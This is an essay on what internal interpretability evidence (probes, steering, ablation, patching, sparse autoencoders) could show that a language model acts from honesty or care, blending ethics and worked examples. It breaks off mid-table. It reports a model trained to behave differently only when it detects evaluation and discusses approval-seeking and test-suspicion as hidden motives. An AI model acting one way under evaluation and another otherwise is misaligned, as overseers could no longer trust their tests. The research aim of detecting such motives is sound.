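# What internal evidence would show that a neural network acts from honesty or care

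## Acting from a value, conforming to it, and what can be observed inside a network

A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to answer people as an assistant. Developers want the assistant to be honest and kind, and much of the time its answers are. Those answers might come from honesty or care, or from something else in the network that produces the same words. Researchers can investigate this through interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Anyone who has a network's weights can record every number it computes on a given input, change any of those numbers, and rerun the rest of the computation. But it is unclear which findings would settle whether the answers come from honesty or care.

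Aristotle distinguishes acting from a value from merely conforming to it in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He asks how people can become just by doing just acts, since someone who does just acts would seem to be just already. He replies that a person can produce a grammatical sentence by luck, or because someone else supplied it, and is a grammarian only if the sentence comes from his own knowledge of grammar. Virtue requires more than a skill does. A well-made pot is good whatever the potter's state of mind, but a just act is done justly only if the agent knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from "a firm and unchangeable character". Aristotle says that knowledge counts for little or nothing towards having a virtue, while the choice and the character count for everything. Someone who knows exactly what honesty requires but is indifferent to it therefore meets only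 the least important condition.

Aristotle's word for firm character is *hexis*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* describes as an active condition that a person has to maintain, so firm character is not mindless routine.

Immanuel Kant drew a similar distinction in 1785 with a shopkeeper who charges everyone, including children, the same fair price because a reputation for overcharging would lose him trade. Suppose a second shopkeeper would like to shortchange people and gives them the right change only because cheating is wrong. Customers get the same honest service from both, but for Kant only the second man acts from duty, while the first merely acts in accordance with it. Kant's reason for caring about the difference was separate from moral praise. He argued that a motive unconnected with morality produces the right act only when circumstances happen to line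 up, and at other times produces the wrong one. The first shopkeeper would charge fair prices only as long as doing so was profitable.

An agent *conforms to* a value when it does what the value recommends, for whatever reason. It *acts from* the value when it does so because of what the value is about, which is roughly the truth for honesty and another's good for care. Its *motive* is the consideration or aim that leads it to act. These definitions are looser than Kant's. He held that helping others out of sympathy has no moral worth, because sympathy is an inclination and not duty. Under the definitions here, someone who helps out of sympathy acts from care, and so does someone moved by the thought that the other person's good matters.

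### Why behaviour leaves the motive open

A customer who watches the first shopkeeper all day learns his prices. To learn more, the customer has to wait for an occasion when cheating would be profitable, such as a visit from a tourist who will never come back. If the shopkeeper overcharges the tourist, that supports the explanation that he is usually honest for profit. If he doesn't, that explanation is weaker but still possible, since he may think someone is watching, or may never have worked out when cheating is safe. Each new occasion rules out some explanations but not others. Aristotle looked beyond the act and took the pleasure or pain that accompanies it as evidence of character. He considered a man temperate if he abstains gladly and self-indulgent if abstaining annoys him.

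Researchers have documented the same gap in neural networks, in cases that have nothing to do with morals. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) notes that many different algorithms can carry out the same task, so a network's success at the task does not show how it succeeds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) collects examples. Some image models identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A small transformer learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) by using a Fourier transform, a method no human would think of using and which researchers understood only in retrospect. The fish classifier resembles Kant's first shopkeeper, since its labels are reliable only as long as the fish are photographed in someone's hands.

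Behaviour can still be useful evidence. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the study of behaviour as inferior to the study of mechanisms, because well-chosen edge cases and patterns of failure can help distinguish one algorithm from another. One such edge case is a photograph of a fish with no hands in it. To test for honesty, a researcher can run a *counterfactual test* by changing one thing in the prompt, such as whether the user would welcome the truth, and measuring how often the assistant still tells the truth. An assistant driven only by approval should tell the truth less often when it is unwelcome.

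But a test covers only situations that someone can stage, and a network may behave differently because they are staged. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints to its Python code only during evaluations. (Type hints are harmless notes about what kind of data a variable holds.) After this training, the model added type hints when the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated. A network that was honest only under the same condition would pass every evaluation it could recognise. This is the main practical reason to look for evidence inside the network.

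### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, and the steps by which a transformer handles text are simple to state. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, set them out roughly as follows. The software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, a *vector*, for each one. In a large model that vector has thousands of entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, in practice from earlier ones. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector they were given. If x is the vector at some position on entering a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

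x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

where attention(x) also depends on the vectors at the earlier positions. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Since the blocks only ever add to it, the vector at the top of the stack is the original token vector plus the contributions of all the blocks along the way, and a researcher can ask which contribution mattered for a given output. A last matrix turns the final vector into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A further formula converts the scores to probabilities, the software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the whole process runs again for the next one.

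A network's *activations* at a given layer and position are the numbers it computes there. They change with the input, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training. For a prompt of 100 tokens, a model with 80 layers produces 8,000 residual-stream vectors, in addition to the activations inside its blocks.

A pattern in the activations is a *representation* if it carries information about something and is available to later computation. Williams and colleagues add a distinction from philosophy between a representation's vehicle and its content. The *vehicle* is the thing in the network, such as a particular pattern of numbers. The *content* is what the pattern is about, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both. So a researcher who reports an "honesty feature" is naming a vehicle by the content they believe it has,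 and they can be wrong about the content even if the vehicle is real.

A vehicle is usually not a single artificial neuron. Sharkey and colleagues review the evidence that neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and keeping the directions nearly at right angles to each other.

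### The assistant as a character

Training has two broad phases. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of books, articles, code and conversations. Much of that text is by or about people, and predicting it well requires some understanding of what they want. Marks and colleagues give an example from the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the opening of a story, Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, but she does not know that he has been pursuing the same job. The network continued the story with David torn between helping a friend and protecting his ambitions, and then writing her a lukewarm reference. To write that, the network has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda does not know. After pretraining, it can continue text in the voices of many such characters, which researchers call *personas*.

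*Post-training* then turns the text predictor into an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: further training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences, and training against a written specification of how the assistant should behave. Some developers train for character directly. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* quotes Anthropic's 2024 announcement that Claude 3 was its first model to get "character training", meant to bring out traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness.

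Marks and colleagues propose that post-training mostly selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, from those the network learned in pretraining. They see the network as something like an author and the Assistant as something like a character in the author's story. They think it reasonable to speak of the character's beliefs and values, but much riskier to speak of the network's. This makes "the assistant values honesty" ambiguous, because an author can write a scrupulously honest character without being honest. They admit that it is unsettled how far this picture holds. At one extreme, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant as a means to them. At the other, it resembles a simulation engine with no aims of its own, and any aims belong to the character. A network at either extreme could produce a great deal of honest and kind text.

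### Reading, steering and ablating a direction

In many interpretability experiments, researchers assume that a concept or trait varies along a line in activation space. A *direction* is that line, written as a vector v, conveniently scaled to length one.

A common way to find v is to take two sets of texts, one with the trait and one with its opposite, and subtract the average activation of the second set from that of the first. Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands. Two honest answers give the activations (5, 2) and (3, 4), with average (4, 3). Two deceptive answers give (0, −1) and (2, −1), with average (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8).

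To *read* the direction, a researcher takes a new activation h and computes the projection

h·v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂

For h = (3, 1) this is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. The honest examples have an average reading of 4.8 and the deceptive ones −0.2. The midpoint is 2.3, so a classifier with its cutoff there would put the new answer just on the honest side. Such a classifier is called a *probe*. Researchers more often fit a probe's weights to labelled examples than obtain them by subtraction, but a linear probe for two classes is still a projection and a cutoff. Applying the probe does not change how the network runs.

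*Steering* changes the activation. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction,

h′ = h + αv

and lets the remaining layers run on h′ in place of h. With α = 2 the activation becomes (4.2, 2.6), and its reading rises by exactly 2, to 4.6. A negative α pushes towards the deceptive side. The thing to observe is the text that comes out, compared with the text at α = 0.

*Ablation* removes the direction instead. The researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along v:

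h′ = h − (h·v)v

Here that gives (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08), which has a reading of zero. If the network's later behaviour depended on the removed part of the activation, that behaviour should now change. The table shows both operations, and its last column is for the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to v.

| Operation | Formula | Result for h = (3, 1) | Reading along v | Reading at right angles to v |
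|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Steering, α = 2 | h + αv | (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Ablation | h − (h·v)v | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 | 1.8 |

Whatever the network stores at right angles to v survives both operations at that layer. Later layers may of course mix things up again.

Ablation can be partial. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) multiplies the subtracted part by a factor between 0 and 1. In the example, a factor of one half would leave a reading of 1.3. The experiment also ablates randomly chosen directions for comparison. Full ablation would set the reading to zero, which is close to the deceptive average of −0.2, so the probe's reading would suggest deception rather than neutrality. Zhang and colleagues describe ablation as setting a component either to zero or to its mean. Setting the component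 along v to its mean would give a reading of 2.3, the average over the four examples.

Lu and colleagues applied the same arithmetic at full scale to study the Assistant persona. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five different instructions per role. They averaged the activations over each role's responses, then subtracted the average over the roles the model had fully adopted from the average for its default behaviour. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Projecting the activations at some point in a conversation onto this axis measures how Assistant-like the persona is there, and adding a multiple of the axis to the activations pushes the model towards or away from the Assistant. A similar axis already exists in pretrained models, where it promotes helpful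 human types such as coaches.

### Activation patching

In steering, the researcher has to choose how strongly to change the activations. In *activation patching*, the researcher instead records a network's activations on one input, runs the network on a second input, and replaces the second run's activation at a chosen layer and position with the recorded one.

Zhang and colleagues explain the method through an experiment by Meng and colleagues on factual recall. On a prompt about the location of the Space Needle, a model predicts "Seattle". Meng and colleagues then corrupted the run by adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" dropped. Next they restored the original activation at a single layer and position, let the corrupted run continue from there, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. Repeating this for every layer and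 position gave a map of where the information was. In general, if F is some measure of the output, such as the probability of a given token, the effect of replacing an internal value o by õ is

ΔF = F(with o replaced by õ) − F(with o as it was)

with everything upstream held as it was.

For honesty, one could run the same question under a prompt that leads to a true answer and under one that leads to a lie, then copy activations from the truthful run into the lying one. In the two-number example, this would mean overwriting (2, −1) with (3, 4). The model may answer truthfully when the activations are copied into one layer but not another, which would narrow down where the difference between the runs takes effect. The activations can also come from a different network. *Represented but misread* (2026) takes them from a different checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at another stage of its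 training.

Patching every component exactly requires a separate run of the model for each one, which takes a lot of compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual shortcut, *attribution patching*, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch. Researchers can then use exact patching only on the promising components.

### Sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs

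Everything so far starts with a concept the researcher already has in mind. Sharkey and colleagues contrast this concept-based approach with reverse engineering, which takes the network apart first and asks afterwards what the parts do. The most common tool for taking it apart is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller-scale network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few active parts. In the form that Zhang and colleagues give, it computes

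a = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = aW_dec + b_dec

Here x is the activation, a is a long list of feature activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, the W's and b's are learned weights, and σ is a nonlinear function which in the simplest version sets negative values to zero. The list a is typically 16 to 128 times longer than x. Each row of W_dec is one *feature*, a direction in the original activation space. Training minimises

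‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

so the autoencoder pays for inaccurate reconstruction and also for using features at all. The constant λ sets the balance between the two costs.

Suppose an autoencoder had three features for the two-number activations above: the honesty direction (0.6, 0.8), the direction (0.8, −0.6) at right angles to it, and a third, roughly (0.95, 0.32). The activation (3, 1) equals 2.6 times the first plus 1.8 times the second, or about 3.16 times the third alone. Using the first two features adds 4.4 to the penalty term, while using the third adds only 3.16, so training favours the third. The honesty feature then has an activation of zero, but the projection of h onto the same direction, which is the probe reading, is still 2.6, so a probe reading and a feature activation can differ even when they share a vector.

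Features don't come with labels, so researchers assign them. As Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) explains, the standard practice is to base a feature's label on the text snippets that activate it most strongly and the output tokens that it directly makes more likely.

An *attribution graph* traces how a network got from one prompt to one output. Its points are features, and its arrows show how much each active feature contributed directly to each later feature and to the output. To calculate these contributions, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, use a *replacement model*, in which a more interpretable component, the cross-layer transcoder, replaces the feed-forward blocks. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to approximate what the blocks compute rather than just to copy an activation. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* also calculates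 the direct contributions of input tokens and of "error nodes", which represent whatever the transcoder failed to capture. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes such graphs as partly revealing the steps behind an output.

### Tools that read and tools that intervene

Some of these tools leave the network's computation unchanged. A probe computes a number from activations that the network would have produced anyway, and a researcher can use a sparse autoencoder on such activations to list which features are active. An attribution graph also belongs in this group, though less clearly, because its arrows represent claims about what influenced what. Those claims are calculated from a stand-in for the network, and they remain predictions until someone changes a feature and observes the output. *circuit-tracer* has one function that computes the graph and another that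 sets features to chosen values to check it.

Steering, ablation and activation patching intervene on a network by changing an activation and running the rest of the computation with the change in place. Zhang and colleagues group methods similarly, rating probing as weak support for causal claims and patching and ablation as strong support. The distinction depends on how a vector is used, since a researcher can project activations onto a direction and also steer with it.

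Anthropic gives a small example in which reading activations and suppressing features lead to different conclusions. The prompt asks for the colour of grass in one word, and the model answers "Green". Two features in the middle layers are active on the same token of the prompt. Both respond to text about green and directly promote green-related words, so a researcher who only read the activations would conclude that both contributed to the answer. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second has no effect. Anthropic's researchers found that the second feature feeds into later features concerned with hexadecimal colour codes, the strings of digits that specify colours on web pages. They then asked the model for the hex value of green, and suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

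## What would count as a motive in a network

Both features in the grass example were about green, but only one affected the answer "Green". Knowing which feature affected the answer does not explain it the way a motive would. To give that kind of explanation, researchers first need some idea of what a motive in a network would be.

Suppose a woman shows a model her plan for a coffee subscription company. She has put her savings into it, will launch in three months, and wants a frank opinion. The plan sets the price at $20 per box, but a table near the end lists costs of $26 per box. The model tells her that she will lose $6 on every box, so each new subscriber will increase her losses.

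At least five motives could lead to that answer. The model might give it because it is true and she asked (honesty), or because she is about to lose her savings (care). It might expect frankness to please her (approval). It might think someone planted the error to see whether it would notice (suspicion of a test). Or it might criticize the plan because the conversation reads like a consultant's review, where a criticism usually comes next (continuing a script).

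*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate a model's bad actions, defines a motivation as a simple, easily stated factor that helps explain what a model does in many situations. By this definition, the wish for approval is the model's motive if it explains the answer about the coffee boxes and much of what the model does elsewhere. The definition does not require a mind, or even a unified agent. The essay allows that one circuit might drive an action while another represents a negative judgement of it. But philosophers disagree about what makes an explanation of this kind true, and so about what would be evidence for it.

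### States, dispositions and interpretations

On a *representationalist* account, a motive is an inner state with the right content and causal role. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) lists three conditions for a desire, drawn from work on language agents: the state has content, it has effects, and it disposes the system to act in ways that would bring about that content if the system's beliefs were true. In the coffee case, a researcher would look for a state whose content is that the woman learns about the loss, then suppress it and see whether the warning disappears. On this account, two networks could give identical answers in every conversation and still have different motives.

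In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein similarly divide the problem into whether language models have internal representations and whether they have robust dispositions to act. In a passage that Friedman and Duede quote, Goldstein and Levinstein say the representationalist approach suits language models because researchers have perfect access to their insides, while behavioural evidence about them is much more limited than it is for humans.

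A *dispositionalist* holds that a system's motives consist in what it tends to do. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a dispositionalist has to consider everything the system is disposed to do, and ask whether something that used its beliefs to satisfy its desires would be disposed to do the same. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure such tendencies. It defines a trait as a score computed from pairs of prompts and responses, such as the percentage of questions answered truthfully, and calls a model consistent to the extent that its scores stay close to a single value. Some philosophers count more than outward acts. Friedman and Duede report a list, which Cappelen and Dever take from Schroeder, on which a system that desires something also tends to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about, and to have its attention captured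 by information that bears on it. A model that cared about the woman's savings should then notice the cost table even if she had only asked about the logo.

*Interpretationists* such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they make rational sense of its behaviour. Dennett calls treating a system this way the *intentional stance*. In a passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, he says that anything whose behaviour is well predicted by this treatment is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". *AI Wellbeing* illustrates the view with a simulated town in which Park and colleagues gave one language-model character the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Little connects the character's many conversations that day except this goal, which also explains why a party gradually took shape.

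Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretationism to language models. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Such attributions can explain how a model introduces a new name for a new thing, which is hard to explain if the model only passes on meanings from human text. Lederman and Mahowald stress that very simple creatures could meet this condition. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism attributes too many mental states to AI systems. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute by speaking of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the desire, whether or not it has desires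 in any deeper sense.

For a representationalist, an internal finding can be evidence of the motive itself. For the other two camps, it is evidence about behaviour that nobody has observed yet, which is still useful because staged tests are limited. Only the representationalist thinks a difference in motive could exist without ever showing up in behaviour.

### The same content, believed, wanted or supposed

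Interpretability researchers often report that a network represents some concept. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such reports leave out most of what people want to know. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the network might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". So researchers need to know the whole *proposition* (something that can be true or false) and the network's *attitude* to it, such as belief, desire, intention or supposition. A system can take any of these attitudes to the same proposition.

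The model might believe that the woman will lose her savings, or have that as a goal. It might also only be considering the possibility, as when it works out that launching at this price would leave her without savings by spring. A probe trained to detect talk of financial ruin could give the same reading in all three cases.

Chalmers calls the attempt to recover such attitudes *propositional interpretability*. Its long-term goal is a *thought log*, a running list of a system's most relevant attitudes. His own sample log is for a chess program, with the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. For the coffee plan, part of a log might look like this:

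Judge (credence 0.95): She loses $6 on every box.
    Goal: She knows how the plan really stands.
    Judge (credence 0.9): If I point out the loss, she will know.
    Action: I point out the loss.

In the log of an approval-seeking model, the goal would be to please the user and the second judgement would be about what pleases her. The first and last lines would be the same. A real model might well have both goals at once, and then a list of its attitudes would not show which of them led to the answer. Chalmers proposes an extension called *reason logging*, which also records which earlier attitudes played a substantial role in producing later ones. These links are the most important part of the log for questions about motives.

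No one can produce such a log yet. To explain why it might be possible, Chalmers distinguishes two ways of assigning content to an inner state, by *information* (the conditions in the world that the state correlates with) and by *use* (the processing and behaviour that the state drives). Wanting depends mostly on use, because a system wants something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. Probes rely on information. To train one, researchers need examples with known labels, and they can easily check a record of an Othello game to see whether there is a black tile on e4. Chalmers notes that it is unclear how to extend the method to goals without independent information about what the goals are. Someone training a probe for care would have to label some of the model's answers as caring, but whether those answers show care is what is in dispute.

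He also suggests that we can ask what a network's goals are without settling whether it has a mind. A thermostat arguably represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70, though few people would say it has desires. A network can have goals in the same minimal sense.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish attitudes by what counts as success for each. A belief is defective if it is false, but someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake by not being one. They argue that the internal states of a purely pretrained model may not be beliefs at all, because their function is to help predict text, and an inaccurate picture of the world would serve that function well if it predicted the text better. Later training that rewards truthfulness can give the states a new function and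 turn them into beliefs. This would help to distinguish honesty from continuing a script if the training really did reward truthfulness, but human raters reward what seems good to them, which is sometimes what they wanted to hear.

### Four standards for belief, and what becomes of them for wanting

The most detailed proposal of this kind concerns belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four standards, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

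*Accuracy* requires that what researchers decode from the representation is mostly true on topics where the model should know the truth, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well. Accuracy alone is not enough, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, correlate with truth in any usable set of examples. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier retested probes by Azaria and Mitchell that had been over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

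*Coherence* requires that the decoded beliefs fit together. A model that strongly believes a claim should strongly disbelieve its negation, and rewording the claim should not change the belief. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, a model should not be confident both that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd, although nobody knows which is true. Coherence is not enough on its own, because a decoder that picked up "most Westerners believe this" instead of the model's own beliefs would pass many of the same tests.

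*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic. A network might keep track of truth differently for each subject, but then nobody could read its beliefs on a new one.

*Use* requires that the model rely on the representation when producing its output, as a person relies on a belief. In one illustration, a model recommends an umbrella for the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it recommends a newspaper instead, the change is evidence of use.

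If a representation of the coffee company's loss met all four standards, the model would believe, in the relevant sense, that the woman loses $6 a box, but we would know no more about its motive for telling her. Herrmann and Levinstein make the general point that having more true beliefs helps a model whether it aims to tell the truth or to deceive.

They do not extend the standards to wanting, but it is fairly clear whether each would apply. Accuracy would not. If the model wants the woman to keep her savings and she loses them, the want is unsatisfied but not inaccurate. The nearest replacement is Chalmers's condition that the system's actions would bring about what it wants if its beliefs were true.

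Only part of the coherence requirement carries over to wants. Wants can conflict without anything having gone wrong, and a kind adviser may want both to encourage the woman and to tell her about the loss. But wants should not depend on wording, so a model that wants her to keep her savings should also want her not to lose them. A model that wants an end should also choose means that it believes will achieve it, at least when no other want conflicts. If it wants her to know about the loss and believes that she skips long answers, it should put the loss in the first line.

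Uniformity also applies to motives, and there it is necessary rather than just convenient, because the firm character that Aristotle required must be evident in more than one kind of situation. It need not involve the same vector in each. Use applies too, but the role to test for is different, since changing a belief should change the means the model chooses, while changing a want should change the end it pursues. For example, a researcher could convince the model that the woman ignores criticism from software but listens to her sister. If the model then suggests showing the cost table to her sister, it is still pursuing the same end by new means.

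Friedman and Duede doubt that standards like these can pick out belief even when a representation meets them. A lawyer may *accept* that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Like beliefs, acceptances guide action, occur across subjects and are consistent with one another. They say philosophers tell the two apart by changing the evidence or the practical stakes, since beliefs follow the evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with the stakes. They conclude that internal tools need to be combined with observations of behaviour across many contexts. That seems right for motives too, and it is compatible with the reasons for looking inside the network. Observing behaviour across contexts shows which explanations are still possible, and an intervention can test one of them without requiring the model to believe that a staged situation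 is real.

### Responding to what makes the act right

Philosophers who write about *moral worth* ask when a person deserves credit for doing the right thing. Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits give closely related accounts, on which the person deserves credit if the considerations that moved them are the ones that made the act right. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that helping him is wrong. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a fellow human being and responds to that, so he deserves credit even though his moral opinions are terrible.

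The warning about the coffee boxes is right because the plan loses money, the woman doesn't know this, she asked, and she will suffer if nobody tells her. On Arpaly's view, a model moved by these facts doesn't also need to think about honesty or morality. This affects what researchers should look for, because an internal feature labelled "honesty" could be inactive while a model acts from honesty, and active while it summarises an essay on the subject. Chalmers makes a similar observation about a feature that Anthropic's researchers labelled as sycophancy, noting that a model can be sycophantic without using the concept of sycophancy, or even having it. Kant would have wanted the model to be moved at least partly by the thought that deceiving her is wrong. Either kind of model could count as acting from a value under the definition used here.

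Markovits gives an example that also bears on how general a motive has to be. A man risks his life to rescue strangers, but he is so devoted to his dog that he would have left them if it had needed him then. Markovits thinks the rescue still has moral worth. Failing to do the right thing in another situation does not prove that the motive was absent in this one, because a stronger motive may have outweighed it. A network's failure to act honestly counts most clearly against a motive of honesty when nothing else important conflicted with honesty.

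### Wanting something for itself

Aristotle's just person chooses the just act for its own sake. Researchers can look for something like this in a model by adapting a test from Ward and colleagues, under which a model *intends* an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome in advance changes the meaning of the model's response. In their example, a user reports having a heart attack and GPT-4 tells the user to call an ambulance. If the user adds that an ambulance is already on its way, GPT-4 suggests taking aspirin instead. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get an ambulance called.

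Suppose the woman in the coffee case mentions that her accountant is about to take her through the cost table. If the model now leaves out the loss and discusses whether the boxes would sell at $30, it had intended her to find out about the loss. A researcher can then test why it wanted her to know by guaranteeing a result that it might have wanted her knowledge to produce. If an investor has promised to cover all her losses, a model that spoke up only to protect her savings has less reason to mention the loss. If she has already given the conversation the highest rating and cannot change it, a model that wanted only the rating has no reason to mention it. An honest model would mention the loss in both cases.

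A model can act from care while telling the woman the truth as a means, as long as it pursues her good as an end in itself.

Ward and colleagues ran their test on multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 had written. The largest models came close to a perfect score for intending helpful and harmless outcomes, and the smallest models in each family scored lowest. This is good evidence that the large models adjust their answers based on outcomes, but weaker evidence about their motives, because a model merely continuing a script about a competent adviser would do the same.

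### Six criteria

These accounts suggest six things to look for before concluding that a model warned the woman out of honesty or care, though none of the works above proposes all six.

1. *Presence*: while answering, the network represents the relevant facts, such as the loss and her not knowing about it.
2. *Use*: changing that representation changes the answer.
3. *The right content*: what drives the answer is about the truth or her good, and not about something that usually accompanies them, such as a high rating.
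4. *Generality*: the same consideration also drives the model's answers about, say, a medical symptom or a draft novel.
5. *Exclusion of rivals*: the evidence would be surprising if the model were acting from approval, suspicion of a test, or a script.
6. *Wanted for itself*: the model still pursues the truth, or her good, when it has nothing further to gain by doing so.

Not everyone would require all six criteria. A strict interpretationist would not require presence, and Markovits's example of the rescuer shows why generality cannot mean that the motive always prevails. The criteria also overlap, since evidence that the model wants something for its own sake usually excludes a rival. Some are much harder to establish than others. A probe can establish presence in an afternoon, but researchers can exclude only the rivals they have thought of, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot*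 warns that a model's real motive may involve concepts alien to humans.

### What each motive predicts

In the original conversation, all five motives lead the model to mention the loss. For each motive, the table shows what a model with only that motive would do if one circumstance changed and everything else stayed the same.

| Change | Honesty | Care | Approval | Suspicion of a test | Script |
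|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She says she only wants encouragement | Still mentions the loss | Still mentions it, more gently | Mentions it less | Still mentions it | Little change if the text still reads like a review |
| The company closed years ago and she is merely curious | Still mentions it | Has little reason to bring it up | Still mentions it if she likes frankness | Still mentions it | Still mentions it |
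| She presents the plan in five minutes, can change nothing, and asks if it looks fine | Will not say it is fine | May wait until afterwards | Says it is fine | Still mentions it | Still mentions it |
| The model has no reason to suspect a test | Still mentions it | Still mentions it | Still mentions it | Mentions it less | Still mentions it |
| Earlier text reads like a motivational speech | Still mentions it | Still mentions it | Still mentions it if she likes frankness | Still mentions it | Mentions it less |

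No row separates all five motives, and only two rows separate honesty from care. The predictions also depend on details. For example, a model that wants approval from a hidden rater, and expects the rater to value frankness, will not flatter the woman just because she asks for encouragement. It is also hard to change only one thing. Telling the model that she presents in five minutes may make the story sound contrived, and so make the model more suspicious that it is being tested. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, whose case investigations are covered later under stated moral reasons, lists such side effects among the common problems with experiments of this kind. It recommends giving less weight to a failed prediction than to a successful one, because the experiment itself may be at fault.

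Another problem on its list concerns motives that work together. Suppose honesty and care are each enough to produce the warning. If a researcher removes whatever depends on honesty, care still produces the warning, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that honesty played no part. Removing only care could lead to the same mistake about care. To discover that either motive is enough, the researcher would have to remove each one separately and also both together.

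The script column raises a different difficulty, because a script and honesty need not be competing explanations. If post-training has given the network an honest character to play, the network could be continuing a script in which the Assistant speaks from honesty. A good enough script for an honest adviser would match the honesty column in every row, and whether it would differ from honesty at all is discussed near the end. For less perfect scripts, intervening on the network's internals gives further predictions. Suppressing the model's representation of how the woman will react should remove the warning if the motive is approval, but not if it is honesty.

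## From a representation that is present to one that is used

Suppressing a network's representation of how the woman will react is informative only if the network uses that representation when it answers. A probe might read her likely reaction from activations that have no effect on the answer, as with the second green feature in the grass example.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for the pattern to misrepresent the property. The third criterion allows representations to explain failures as well as successes. If a model reviewing a business plan misreads the cost of a coffee box as $2.60 and therefore praises the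 profit margin, its bad advice comes from misrepresenting the plan and is not evidence of dishonesty.

*Use and usability* (2026) makes a similar point about brains. If a state in one brain area cannot influence a second area, the second area cannot use that state, even if an outside decoder could read it easily.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes a number x, computes three hidden values from it, and combines them into an output y:

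h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals the input. A probe can read x perfectly from h₁, but the network multiplies h₁ by zero, so h₁ has no effect.

A representation is *causally necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour stops, or becomes much rarer, when researchers remove only that representation. It is *causally sufficient* if the behaviour appears when they add the representation to runs that lack it. Both properties are relative to a range of inputs, and in large networks they are usually matters of degree. The table shows the output of the small network after three interventions.

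| Unit | Input 5, unit set to 0 | Input 1, unit's value copied from a run on 5 | Input 1, unit set to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 5 | 1 | 1 |
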